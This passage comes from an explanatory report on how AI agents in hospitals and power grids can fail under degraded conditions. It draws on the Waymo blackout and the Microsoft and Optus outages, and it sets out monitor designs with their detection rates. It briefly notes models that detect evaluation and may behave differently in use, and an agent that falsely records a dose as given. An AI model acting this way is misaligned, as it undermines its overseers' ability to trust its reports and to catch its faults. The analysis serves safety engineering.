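Like language-model agents, driverless cars must choose between acting, stopping and asking for help. Partial inputs caused a well-documented failure among them on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could still see the road but had lost those signals.

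Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

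In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals had failed by noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the total counts stops rather than cars.

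Standing still was the cautious choice for the Waymo cars' software, but it was less safe for everyone else. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

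The city concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. But its records show that the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., before Waymo's requests surged, and had to move a Waymo car that was in their way.

Waymo says its practice of asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how that can be true and still give no warning of a bigger one. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. If a car needs help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and the workers keep up easily. If it needs help after every 30 minutes of driving, nearly 27 requests would arrive each minute and the workers can answer only 20. The queue grows until enough cars are standing still to slow the flow of new requests, which happens when

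waiting time = 800 / 20 − 30 = 10 minutes

At that point, 200 cars, a quarter of the fleet, are stopped at any moment. Doubling the need for help has increased the wait from almost nothing to ten minutes. According to KQED, Waymo actually has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, but the company has not published how long a request takes.

The same thing could happen to agents that ask for approval whenever they are unsure. If a hospital's laboratory feed failed, every agent would become uncertain at once, and they would all interrupt nurses who were already busy because of the same failure.

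Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This gives the cars more freedom when conditions are degraded, whereas the usual advice is to give an agent less. Waymo can defend this choice because its cars have already crossed thousands of dark signals. A hospital would rarely have that much evidence about how its agent behaves in a given kind of failure.

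### Designing a fallback

Engineers have to decide before a failure what the agent will do in one. The design has three steps.

Software outside the agent watches for signs of degradation by tracking how long the model takes to answer, how old each feed's latest reading is, how many tool calls fail, and how many requests for human help are waiting. It can also send the model test cases with known answers to check whether its performance has worsened. Staff need to agree on a threshold for each sign in advance. The agent can report problems too, but a degraded model can't reliably assess its own condition.

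**The software withdraws the permissions that depend on whatever has failed** and leaves the others. If the laboratory feed stops, the agent can no longer release potassium, but it can still order bed linen. Permissions work best if they expire on their own. The cabinet might accept the agent's commands for 60 seconds at a time and renew that period only while every check passes, so the permission lapses if the monitoring software crashes. FirstEnergy had the reverse arrangement in 2003, when its alarm program failed and operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

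The system can **switch to something simpler** by passing the task to a basic controller or moving the equipment to a safe state. A basic controller follows a few fixed rules, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of failsafe. The controller must not depend on the part that failed, so it needs its own sensors and power and should run near the equipment rather than in the provider's data centre.

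Returning to normal operation needs a stricter test than leaving it. If a feed fails for ten seconds in every minute, an agent that resumes at each good reading will repeatedly take and give up control. AWS had this problem in October 2025, when its health checks repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. A hospital might withdraw an agent's permission after three missed readings but restore it only after 30 minutes of good readings.

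### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the right fallback for the evening potassium, but not for some other tasks on the same ward. Suppose an agent uses readings from a patient's monitor to adjust a drip of norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. The drug wears off within minutes, so if the readings freeze and the agent stops the pump, the patient's blood pressure could collapse.

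A better fallback is for the pump to hold the last rate a clinician approved, sound an alarm, and wait for a nurse to measure the pressure by hand. Even this is safe only briefly, because the patient may be getting better or worse, and either change would make the old rate wrong. Staff therefore also have to set a time limit for the hold.

On a grid, suppose an agent controls a 200-megawatt battery that is supplying 120 megawatts during the evening peak. If it loses its connection and shuts the battery off, the grid loses 120 megawatts at once and the other generators have to make up the difference. A simple local controller can keep the battery running and respond to the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. Many generators already use a rule called droop control:

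extra power = (fall in frequency / normal frequency) / *R* × rated power

Here *R* is the droop setting, commonly about 5 percent. If the frequency falls by 0.06 hertz from the normal 60, the battery adds (0.06 / 60) / 0.05 × 200 = 4 megawatts. The controller needs only a frequency reading, which it can take where the battery connects to the grid. It doesn't account for tomorrow's prices or a line out for repair, so it will run the battery less well than the agent did. With 240 megawatt-hours left, the battery lasts two hours at 120 megawatts, so the grid operator has to find other supply before then.

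| Task | Effect of stopping | Safer fallback | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening potassium | Late dose | Keep the drawer closed and page the nurse | The harm from further delay |
| Norepinephrine drip | Blood pressure may collapse | Hold the last approved rate and sound an alarm | Any change in the patient |
| Grid battery | Sudden loss of 120 megawatts | Droop control at the battery | Two hours of charge |

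A fallback that is safe for one machine can also be dangerous when many use it at once. Hundreds of Waymo cars waiting at dark signals can obstruct a city, even though a single one is only a nuisance. If ten such batteries depended on one provider and all shut off during its outage, the grid would lose 1,200 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Testing each battery alone would not reveal this risk.

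### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A fallback can also help cause an outage. On 12 November 2026, most Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email. Microsoft recorded that the outage affected users for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the failure to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI".

Microsoft runs two systems of gateways, the servers that carry traffic to its services, so that one can take over from the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved to the system that also served email. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft called this a normal resilience measure. But nearly 14 percent of that system's capacity was out of service, and its software had a defect that had been dormant since July. The extra load and the missing capacity together triggered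 the defect. As servers froze, software sent their traffic to the remaining ones, and within two hours more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

Repair was slow because each server that returned faced a backlog of requests and froze again, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Agents could add to such a backlog because they can retry continuously. The usual remedy is to spread retries out by having each program wait a random time before trying again and double the maximum wait after every failure. If the first maximum is two seconds, the tenth is 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

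The outage also left some AI products with partial inputs, because the connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's products read Microsoft mail returned errors for many requests. An agent has to distinguish such an error from an empty inbox.

Messages that get through may be very late. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages. An order sent on Thursday could therefore have arrived on Saturday, after the sender had phoned to cancel it.

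Microsoft could restore the connection but could not tell customers which of their tasks had gone through. The council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment and application services closed through the following weekend, even as Microsoft's systems returned. It reopened them one at a time after checks, and all were running by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. The delay inconvenienced residents for a few days. A hospital often can't wait that long, so it needs a quicker way to find out what happened during the outage.

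### A supply order that nobody acknowledged

Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a hypothetical hospital agent that orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent. A staff member phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. When the connection returns, the agent's record still reads "awaiting confirmation".

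The agent can't work out from the silence whether to send the order again. Either the order was lost on the way out or the reply was lost on the way back. If each message has the same independent chance *f* of being lost, then

P(supplier has the order, given no reply) = (1 − *f*) / (2 − *f*)

This is close to one half when *f* is small, and 49.7 percent with a 1 percent chance of loss. An agent that tries again would therefore buy a second shipment about half the time, and one that gives up would leave the hospital without supplies about half the time.

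A unique transaction identifier solves much of this problem. The software creates and saves the identifier before the first attempt, then sends it with every attempt. The supplier stores it with the order. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the supplier's system returns the original result instead of creating another order. Programmers call such an action idempotent, meaning repeating it has no further effect.

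This works only under certain conditions:

- The retry has to carry the original identifier. A model that writes the order afresh may invent a new one, and compaction may remove the old one from its context window, so the software around the model should keep it.
- The supplier has to remember the identifier for long enough. If it deletes identifiers after 24 hours and the agent retries after 30, the second request looks new.
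- A changed order needs a new identifier. If the quantity changes but the identifier doesn't, the supplier should reject the request rather than guess which quantity is right.
- The order has to go through the supplier's system. If the nurse places a replacement order by phone, the system has no identifier to match it with.

The phone call is the reason the hospital also needs reconciliation, which means checking after an interruption which actions really took effect before work resumes. Someone, or the agent with read-only access, compares the unfinished tasks with the supplier's records and with notes that staff made during the outage:

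| What the records show | Next step |
|---|---|
| The supplier has the order | Mark it as placed and send nothing |
| The supplier has no order, but staff placed one by phone | Link the phone order to the task and cancel the agent's request |
| Neither exists | Check that the need and the approval still hold, then send with the original identifier |
| The supplier can't say | Leave the task open and ask a person to decide |

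The third row needs care if the agent sent its order by email. The supplier may have no record because the message is still queued, and with a 48-hour retry period it could arrive after the hospital has sent a replacement order. Using the original identifier protects against this if the supplier checks it on every route. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) also warned that companies could create duplicates by rerunning automated work without checking its status.

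Even a correct record doesn't show that the purchase is still wanted. A manager may have approved 200 boxes when the shelves were nearly empty, but a day later another hospital may have lent some, or the patient who needed them may have moved. An approval should state the quantity, maximum price and expiry time, and software should check all three when the agent sends the order. If the approval expires during the outage, it goes back to the manager. That delay could hurt someone in an emergency, so urgent supplies need a named deputy who can approve them by phone.

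The same method applies to the potassium command that timed out at 18:05. If every attempt carries the same identifier, a resend can't open the drawer twice. But during an outage a nurse may have given the dose from another cabinet and recorded it on paper, so staff have to enter their paper records before the agent gets its permissions back. The agent can then regain those permissions in stages, starting with reading and drafting and ending with releasing drugs.

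The hospital also needs to be able to hold the agent back during the failure. If the override requires staff to log in through the identity service that failed, they can't use the override when they most need it.

### What degraded running means for the three views

An advice-only arrangement is most robust when the agent becomes completely unavailable, provided staff still have the means and skill to work without it. It is less robust when the inputs are incomplete or the model is worse, because recommendations keep arriving and look the same as before. A ward could reasonably turn the advice off then, even though the agent has no power to act.

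The Waymo case shows a weakness in approval gates, which many versions of limited action rely on. The gate was safe on ordinary days but became part of the problem when every car needed approval at once. Limits that software can check without asking anyone don't have this weakness, and they still hold when the model gets worse. This favours narrow permissions with a tested fallback over a general rule to ask when in doubt.

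The power cut partly supports the agent-first view, since the cars that crossed by themselves blocked the streets less than those that waited. But Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals. Tane's scheme relies on the agent to call for help in a failure nobody has prepared for, and a degraded model may not detect that it needs help.

Eurasia Review suggests a small test that any buyer could request. The vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts but doesn't confirm, an employee checks the order by another route, and the vendor then reconnects the agent. The hospital should end up with exactly one authorised purchase, and the next shift should be able to work out what happened.

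A fuller trial would use a simulated hospital or grid with all its agents running at once, because a queue like Waymo's doesn't appear when agents are tested one at a time. Testers would cut off the provider, freeze some data feeds, replace the model with a weaker one without telling anyone, and then restore everything with a backlog of late messages. In some runs the agents would decide when to stop, ask or continue, and in others outside software would narrow their permissions and start the fallback. Staff would also work through the same failures without agents, and with agents that could only advise.

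Testers would have to score the harm from stopping as strictly as the harm from acting. The most informative failures would be those the designers of the fallback had not listed. If agents acting alone handled those failures with less harm than the outside software and the staff did, that would be strong evidence for letting agents act first. If the agents mostly carried on as though nothing had happened, the outside limits would be necessary. The trial could also weaken the case for limiting a degraded agent to advice, if staff made worse decisions with its advice than with no agent.

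## How quickly can these failures be detected?

Withdrawing a permission or paging a nurse can limit the harm from a failure only after a person or program has noticed it. A crashed program can set off an alarm in half a minute, but staff may have to check a model's work for hours or days to be sure it has become slightly worse. The table pairs each failure with the signal likely to reveal it soonest. The delays are based on invented but reasonable settings, such as a test every five minutes.

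| Failure | Signal that reveals it soonest | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| A program stops running | Missed heartbeats | 20 to 30 seconds |
| A feed is running but its data is frozen | Age of the newest reading | 3 minutes |
| Every part is running but the service doesn't work | End-to-end test | Up to 6 minutes |
| A meter or record is wrong | Disagreement with other readings | One reading, once the error is large enough |
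| A command has no effect but the agent reports success | Confirmation from the equipment | Seconds |
| A summary drops a standing instruction | Comparison with a stored list of rules | Until the next compaction |
| Two orders conflict | Software that compares orders for the same patient or equipment | Seconds after the second order |
| The model makes more mistakes than before | Audit of a sample of outputs | 2 to 3 hours for a large rise |
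| A handover omits a vital fact | A person who reads the source | Hours, or never |

### Heartbeats and test alarms

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Suppose an agent sends one every 10 seconds and monitoring software raises an alarm after three misses. If the agent crashes, the alarm sounds 20 to 30 seconds later, depending on when in the cycle it stopped.

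Waiting for a third miss reduces false alarms. If the network loses 1 percent of heartbeats at random, two in a row go missing about once a day, but three in a row only about once every four months. A hospital that waited for three misses on each of 200 programs would still get nearly two false alarms a day.

A heartbeat check won't detect frozen data, because the program reading the data is still running and sends its heartbeats on time. A freshness alarm can detect it by comparing the time of the newest measurement with the clock. If a bedside monitor reports every minute and the freshness limit is three minutes, the alarm sounds three minutes after the last good reading. Software can also check for values that never change. Most physical measurements vary slightly, so twenty identical readings suggest a stuck sensor, even if each has a new timestamp. The exception is when the display rounds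 the values enough to hide the variation.

Laboratory results are harder to monitor because they arrive only when someone has ordered a test. The absence of a new potassium level for one patient is normal, so the alarm has to watch the whole feed. If a laboratory sends 60 results an hour at random moments, the chance of ten minutes without any is

e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000, and an alarm is justified. If only six results an hour arrive at night, it takes 100 minutes of silence to be equally sure. Faults that start in quiet hours therefore tend to last longer.

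An end-to-end test sends an artificial case through the whole service and checks the result. A control room could generate a test alarm every five minutes and require it to appear on an operator's screen within one minute. A failure would then go unnoticed for at most six minutes, and for three and a half on average. In 2003, such a test would have exposed the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm program by 14:20, twelve minutes before a neighbouring utility first called.

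To test the ward agent, the hospital could invent a patient with dangerously high potassium and check that the agent declines to release another dose. The test has to follow the same path as real work without opening a real drawer, and it has to look real to the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

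### Checking readings against each other

Some wrong values arrive on time from equipment that seems healthy. Software can catch them if other readings limit what the correct values could be. Suppose two pipes carry water into a small network and one carries it out. The inflow meters read 100 and 50 litres per second, and the outflow meter is stuck at 180. The outflow should be about 150, so the readings are out of balance by 30.

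Each meter has a standard error of 5, the typical size of its random errors. The errors of three independent meters combine to

√(5² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 8.7

and the imbalance is 30 / 8.7 ≈ 3.5 standard errors. If all the meters were working, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,900 checks.

The imbalance doesn't show which meter is wrong. The readings would balance if either inflow were 30 higher or the outflow were 30 lower. The meters could also all be correct if a storage tank was emptying into the network. If a second outflow meter read 152, matching the combined inflow, that would suggest the first outflow meter is faulty.

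The check may also reveal the fault long after it began. If the meter froze when the true flow was 180, its reading was correct at first. An alarm set at three standard errors would not sound until the imbalance reached 26, when the true flow had fallen to about 154. That could take hours if demand is steady.

Grid operators apply the same idea to thousands of readings at once. A state estimator has more measurements than it strictly needs, so it finds the voltages that fit all of them best. It then calculates a residual for each measurement, the difference between the measured value and the fitted one, and adds them up:

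*J* = Σ (residual / standard error)²

If the meters are healthy, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution that depends on the number of surplus measurements. If *J* is too large, the software removes the measurement whose residual is largest relative to its expected size and solves again.

The water network has one surplus measurement. The best fit moves each reading by 10, so *J* = 3 × (10 / 5)² = 12, well above the 6.6 that healthy meters exceed only 1 percent of the time. All three residuals are the same size, so the software can't identify which reading to remove. A real grid usually has enough surplus measurements to identify the bad reading.

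These tests assume that the network model is correct. In 2003, MISO's model wrongly listed a line as in service, so accurate readings disagreed with it. An agent that discarded any reading that didn't fit the model could have thrown away the only accurate information it had.

Hospitals can do similar bookkeeping. If a cabinet holds 40 doses at the start of a shift and the agent records 12 as given, 28 should remain. If 29 remain, one of the recorded doses never left the cabinet. A nightly count would catch a false completion like the ward agent's 18:05 entry within a day, and a cabinet that counts its own stock could catch it immediately.

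### Auditing an agent's output

People have to check a sample of handover notes to find out whether they have become less accurate, because no meter can detect this. A few errors may be bad luck, so staff need a rule for deciding when errors are cause for concern. The cumulative-sum test, from factory quality control, helps by keeping a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct output.

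Suppose an agent normally makes a serious error in 2 percent of its notes, and a fault raises this to 10 percent. Each checked note changes the score according to how much better the higher rate explains the result:

- An error adds ln(0.10 / 0.02) = 1.609.
- A correct note adds ln(0.90 / 0.98) = −0.085.

The score never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold of 4. Once the fault has begun, the average change per note is

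0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085 ≈ 0.084

and the score takes roughly 4 / 0.084 ≈ 47 notes to reach the threshold. If staff check 20 an hour, that is nearly two and a half hours. The checked notes contain about five serious errors by then. If staff check only one note in ten, the agent has written about 47 bad ones in all.

A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms:

| Threshold | Checked notes before a real fault raises an alarm | Time at 20 an hour | False alarms when nothing is wrong |
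|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 1.2 hours | About every 13 hours |
| 4 | 47 | 2.4 hours | About every 4 days |
| 6 | 71 | 3.6 hours | About every 4 weeks |

Smaller faults take far longer to detect. If the error rate rises only from 2 to 3 percent, a test designed for that change needs well over 1,000 checked notes at the same threshold, which takes more than 50 hours. A provider can therefore run a slightly degraded model for weeks without noticing, as Anthropic did in 2025.

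Careless checking also delays detection. If reviewers miss half of all errors, they see error rates of 1 and 5 percent. A test designed for those rates requires about 97 notes, or almost five hours. The delay is likely to be longest for omissions, which are the hardest errors to spot.

Sometimes nobody can tell yet whether an output was right. For example, a recommendation to send a patient home may look sound until she returns three days later. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, quote researchers who found that correct answers for deployed systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants disagreed about how often to check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly.

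The NIST report collects expert opinion rather than measured detection times, so it can't show how long faults last in practice. But it identifies the scattered logs of distributed systems as a practical cause of delay. A hospital agent's model, tools and patient records may belong to three organisations, and reconstructing one bad decision could mean getting logs from all of them.

### Monitors that watch every step

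Software can monitor an agent continuously if it looks for unusual behaviour instead of judging whether each answer is right. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors of this kind on 2,823 runs, mostly with small models. The main monitor learned what normal steps look like from the text, tool calls and results in successful runs, then used a cumulative-sum alarm to flag runs that drifted from normal. Scoring a step took about 0.2 milliseconds, far less time than a call to a model.

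Speed was not the weakness. How much the monitor detected depended on whether a fault changed the agent's behaviour:

| Fault planted in the run | Share detected, by deployment |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
| The agent drifts from its goal | 66–86% in four of five deployments |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

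Of these failures, the wrong document is the closest to the outdated wiki page at Amazon. An agent behaves much the same whether it follows a good manual or a bad one, so its behaviour is little help in detecting the error. When Dubey added measurements of the content itself, detection of corrupted content rose from 28 to 59 percent. A plausible wrong number still could not be detected without an outside source to compare it with.

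Simple checks did better than the learned monitor where they applied. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96 percent of failures, with no false alarms in 63 good runs. On the same runs, the learned monitor caught 54 percent of failures and raised 11 false alarms. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 93 percent of failures, again without false alarms. These tasks suited the checks because each had a total to recalculate and a known list of calls. A drug round has a list of doses to check against, but nothing similar exists for deciding whether a handover mentions the right symptoms.

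A hospital would also have to recalibrate a learned monitor whenever it changed the model. Dubey calibrated a monitor on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and used it on Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. The monitor did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75 percent of good runs. A ward that switched to a backup provider during an outage could be left without a working monitor, unless staff had already prepared one for the backup.

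A second model used as a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55 percent of the faults and raised false alarms about 5 percent of the time. It found all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18 percent of the cases where the agent had received corrupted data. The learned monitor caught all of the corrupted-data cases in that set, so running both would cover more faults than either alone. Newer models may be better judges, but they would need the same outside information to recognise a wrong value that looks plausible.

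Other work also suggests that computing time is no longer the main obstacle to fast detection. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the chance that a run will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that chance falls below a set level. It adds less than 50 milliseconds for robots and about 100 milliseconds for automated driving. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) takes a median of 7 microseconds per run, but it mainly catches failed tool calls.

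That monitor also shows that a filter that takes little compute can do worse than stopping the agent at random. In one comparison, it stopped the agent on 186 tasks, 100 of which an unmonitored agent got wrong. Stopping the agent on 186 tasks chosen at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. One of the monitor's rules, which looked for suspect numbers, was partly reacting to numbered lists and dates.

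### Can agents find their own faults?

Agent-first systems often depend on the agent to notice that its own work has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. An agent detected the fault in about a third of them, but this never led to the fault being removed. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if anyone had used it.

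The sample contains only failures, so this doesn't show that agents never recover. A run in which the agent noticed and repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study also used AI tools to label the faults. The unused evidence is the more useful result, because a separate checker reading the same record could often have found it.

Finding the source of a fault is harder than noticing it, so an operator may know within seconds that something is wrong but take much longer to find the cause. Dubey cites *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues, in which automated diagnosis identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step 14.2 percent of the time. Those results predate the current models.

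In Dubey's experiment, the agent recovered 45 percent of failed runs when software told it which check had failed and had it redo the work, compared with 16 percent when it simply tried again. In many of these runs, the agent already had the facts it needed but had not gone back to them unprompted.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025, an outage that did not involve an AI agent prevented many customers of the Australian phone company Optus from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. According to AAP, an independent review led by Kerry Schott found that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over about 14 hours in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and far western New South Wales. Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure* that the outage was linked to two deaths.

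Nokia's engineers were upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic, and had finished 15 without trouble. According to the review, as summarised in Lorin Hochstein's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), they then isolated the sixteenth without rerouting its traffic. Ordinary calls switched to another route automatically but emergency calls did not, so an ordinary test call would not have revealed the fault.

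Alerts went off at both Nokia and Optus during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained their alerts, but did not investigate further. The engineers who checked the finished upgrade did not notice that call failures were rising. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which could not show a failure in one region.

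Customers noticed that emergency calls were failing before Optus did. Five people told the company's call centres that they could not reach Triple Zero, but staff did not pass their warnings on. A situation report that Australia's Department of Infrastructure wrote six days later describes Optus as "apparently unaware" of the failure.

Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, did not notice the Optus outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra told a parliamentary inquiry it had found no evidence of failed calls on its side. It learned of the outage from an Optus press conference. A call that never arrives leaves no trace at the receiving end, so the outage looked the same as a day with few calls.

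The department says the fault first affected calls at 12:17 a.m. According to EFTM (2025), it ended at 2:34 p.m., 14 minutes after someone asked engineers to reverse the change. Detection therefore took up nearly all of the outage, and a faster alarm could have shortened it by more than 12 hours, compared with minutes for a faster repair.

Optus took even longer to learn how many people were affected. SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports that a follow-up message said perhaps 10 calls were affected. At 7:50 p.m., according to Information Age, an analysis found 100 affected customers. Staff began calling them at 8:34 p.m., six hours after the repair, and nine minutes later a customer told them of a death. Within a week, Optus had counted 631 affected calls, which the review later revised to 605. The communications regulator,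 ACMA (2026), has since sued Optus, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions.

The review blames a lack of care and of discipline in following procedures. Hochstein objects that the engineers correctly carried out a procedure that three reviewers had approved, and that one engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution. He asks why the alerts seemed harmless at the time. For anyone designing a monitor, that question matters more than blame, because an agent that knew about the upgrade could have dismissed the alerts for the same plausible reason.

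Automatic test calls from each region every five minutes would probably have revealed the failure in about six minutes. Australian rules require phone companies to minimise calls that are not genuine, so Optus would have had to arrange such tests with Telstra. Counting failures by region would have needed no extra calls. On average, ten emergency calls came from the affected areas every 14 minutes, of which seven or eight failed, although fewer calls would have come after midnight. If those areas produced a tenth of Optus's emergency calls, the same failures would have lowered the national success rate by only 7.5 percentage points.

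### Alarm overload

Optus had alarms, but its engineers had learned that alarms during an upgrade are usually harmless. Adding more alarms can strengthen that expectation. Real faults are rare, so even if a monitor is fairly accurate, most of its alerts will be false alarms.

Suppose a hospital's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and 20 go wrong. A monitor as accurate as Dubey's learned monitor would flag about 11 of the 20 failed tasks and about 170 of the 980 good ones, so only one alarm in 17 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to investigate, staff would spend 15 hours a day on them, and they would soon stop looking closely.

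The simple checks raised no false alarms in 127 good runs at the normal setting, but 127 runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, or about 23 false alarms a day here. Staff could cope with that many, since nearly half the alarms would be real. A hospital should therefore start with checks that are rarely wrong, even if they cover fewer kinds of fault, and use learned monitors to choose which outputs people audit.

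A single fault can set off hundreds of alarms. If a laboratory data feed stops, every agent that uses it will raise an alarm about stale data. Software can group these alarms by their shared source and show the operator one message about the feed.

Silencing alarms during maintenance is riskier, as the Optus case shows. Before starting work, engineers could list the alarms they expect and how long each should last. Any other alarm, or an expected one that lasts longer than listed, would go to someone outside the upgrade team, because the team is the most likely to assume that the upgrade explains whatever happens.

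### How much delay each view can tolerate

The number of mistakes an agent makes before anyone detects a fault is roughly

actions per hour × error rate × hours to detect

If an agent takes 20 actions an hour and gets 10 percent of them wrong, it will make about five mistakes in the 2.4 hours it takes to detect the problem. At 200 actions an hour, it will make 48.

If the agent only gives advice, the person reading it will catch some mistakes before anyone acts on them. Staff can speed up detection by recording each recommendation they reject and why. This helps only if they check the advice against a source other than the agent's own account. A person who accepts nearly every recommendation produces little data, and a gradual decline could go undetected for as long as it would without them.

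A hospital can use the formula to limit how quickly an agent acts. Suppose it will accept at most one wrong dose, on average, before it detects a fault. If the fault makes 10 percent of doses wrong and takes 2.4 hours to detect, the agent may release ten doses in that time, or about four an hour. Better monitoring would justify a higher limit. Software can also run its quickest checks before an action takes effect, so that any mistakes they catch don't reach the patient.

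Agent-first systems can tolerate slow detection only where people can undo the agent's mistakes. Automated checks are fast enough to keep up with an agent, but the evidence so far shows they work best on loops, failed calls and sums that don't add up. An agent that follows the wrong document could take hundreds of actions before an audit revealed it. Tane proposes that agents investigate the small anomalies that people ignore. At Optus, an agent could have helped by looking at failed phone calls by region, but it could also have dismissed the alerts as side effects of the upgrade.

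A trial in a simulated hospital or control room could show which is more likely. Testers would introduce faults at random times, including some that affected only one region or one kind of patient, and some during planned maintenance. Staff without agents, agents on their own and agents with outside monitors would all face the same faults. Testers would adjust the alarms so that each group had the same number of false alarms per shift, since otherwise the system that raised alarms most readily would look the fastest.

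Researchers comparing agents, outside monitors and staff would record how long each fault went unnoticed by anyone able to act on it, and how many irreversible mistakes happened in that time. They would report the slowest tenth of detections separately, because an average over many crashes found in seconds could hide a fault that lasted 13 hours. If agents on their own found even those slow faults before doing anything irreversible, that would be the best evidence yet for letting them act first. If only the outside monitors did, hospitals and utilities would have a basis for limiting how fast agents can act. If staff found the quiet faults faster than both, their jobs would be the last to cut when agents are introduced.

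## Can people take over in time?

An alarm is useful only if someone can do the work the agent has stopped doing. All three views rely on a person at some point. A nurse has to tell good advice from bad when the agent only advises, and an engineer may have to take over a half-finished repair at three in the morning when the agent acts first.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people may be badly placed to take over from automatic systems in factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

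Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can check its decisions in real time.

People who take over need skills and knowledge, but without use the skills fade and the knowledge becomes slow to recall. They also need to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so a person who is out of practice has to do a job that takes more skill than usual.

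She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Hospitals that adopt agents now are in the same position, because today's nurses learned to do a drug round without an agent and their successors may not.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure unfolds. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can run on safely for several minutes, a person has time to work out the problem. If it fails within seconds, only an automatic response is quick enough. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. For failures in between, people can gain time by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. She also suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. At one plant she knew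 of, the night operators switched to manual control whenever managers were away.

### Following wrong advice

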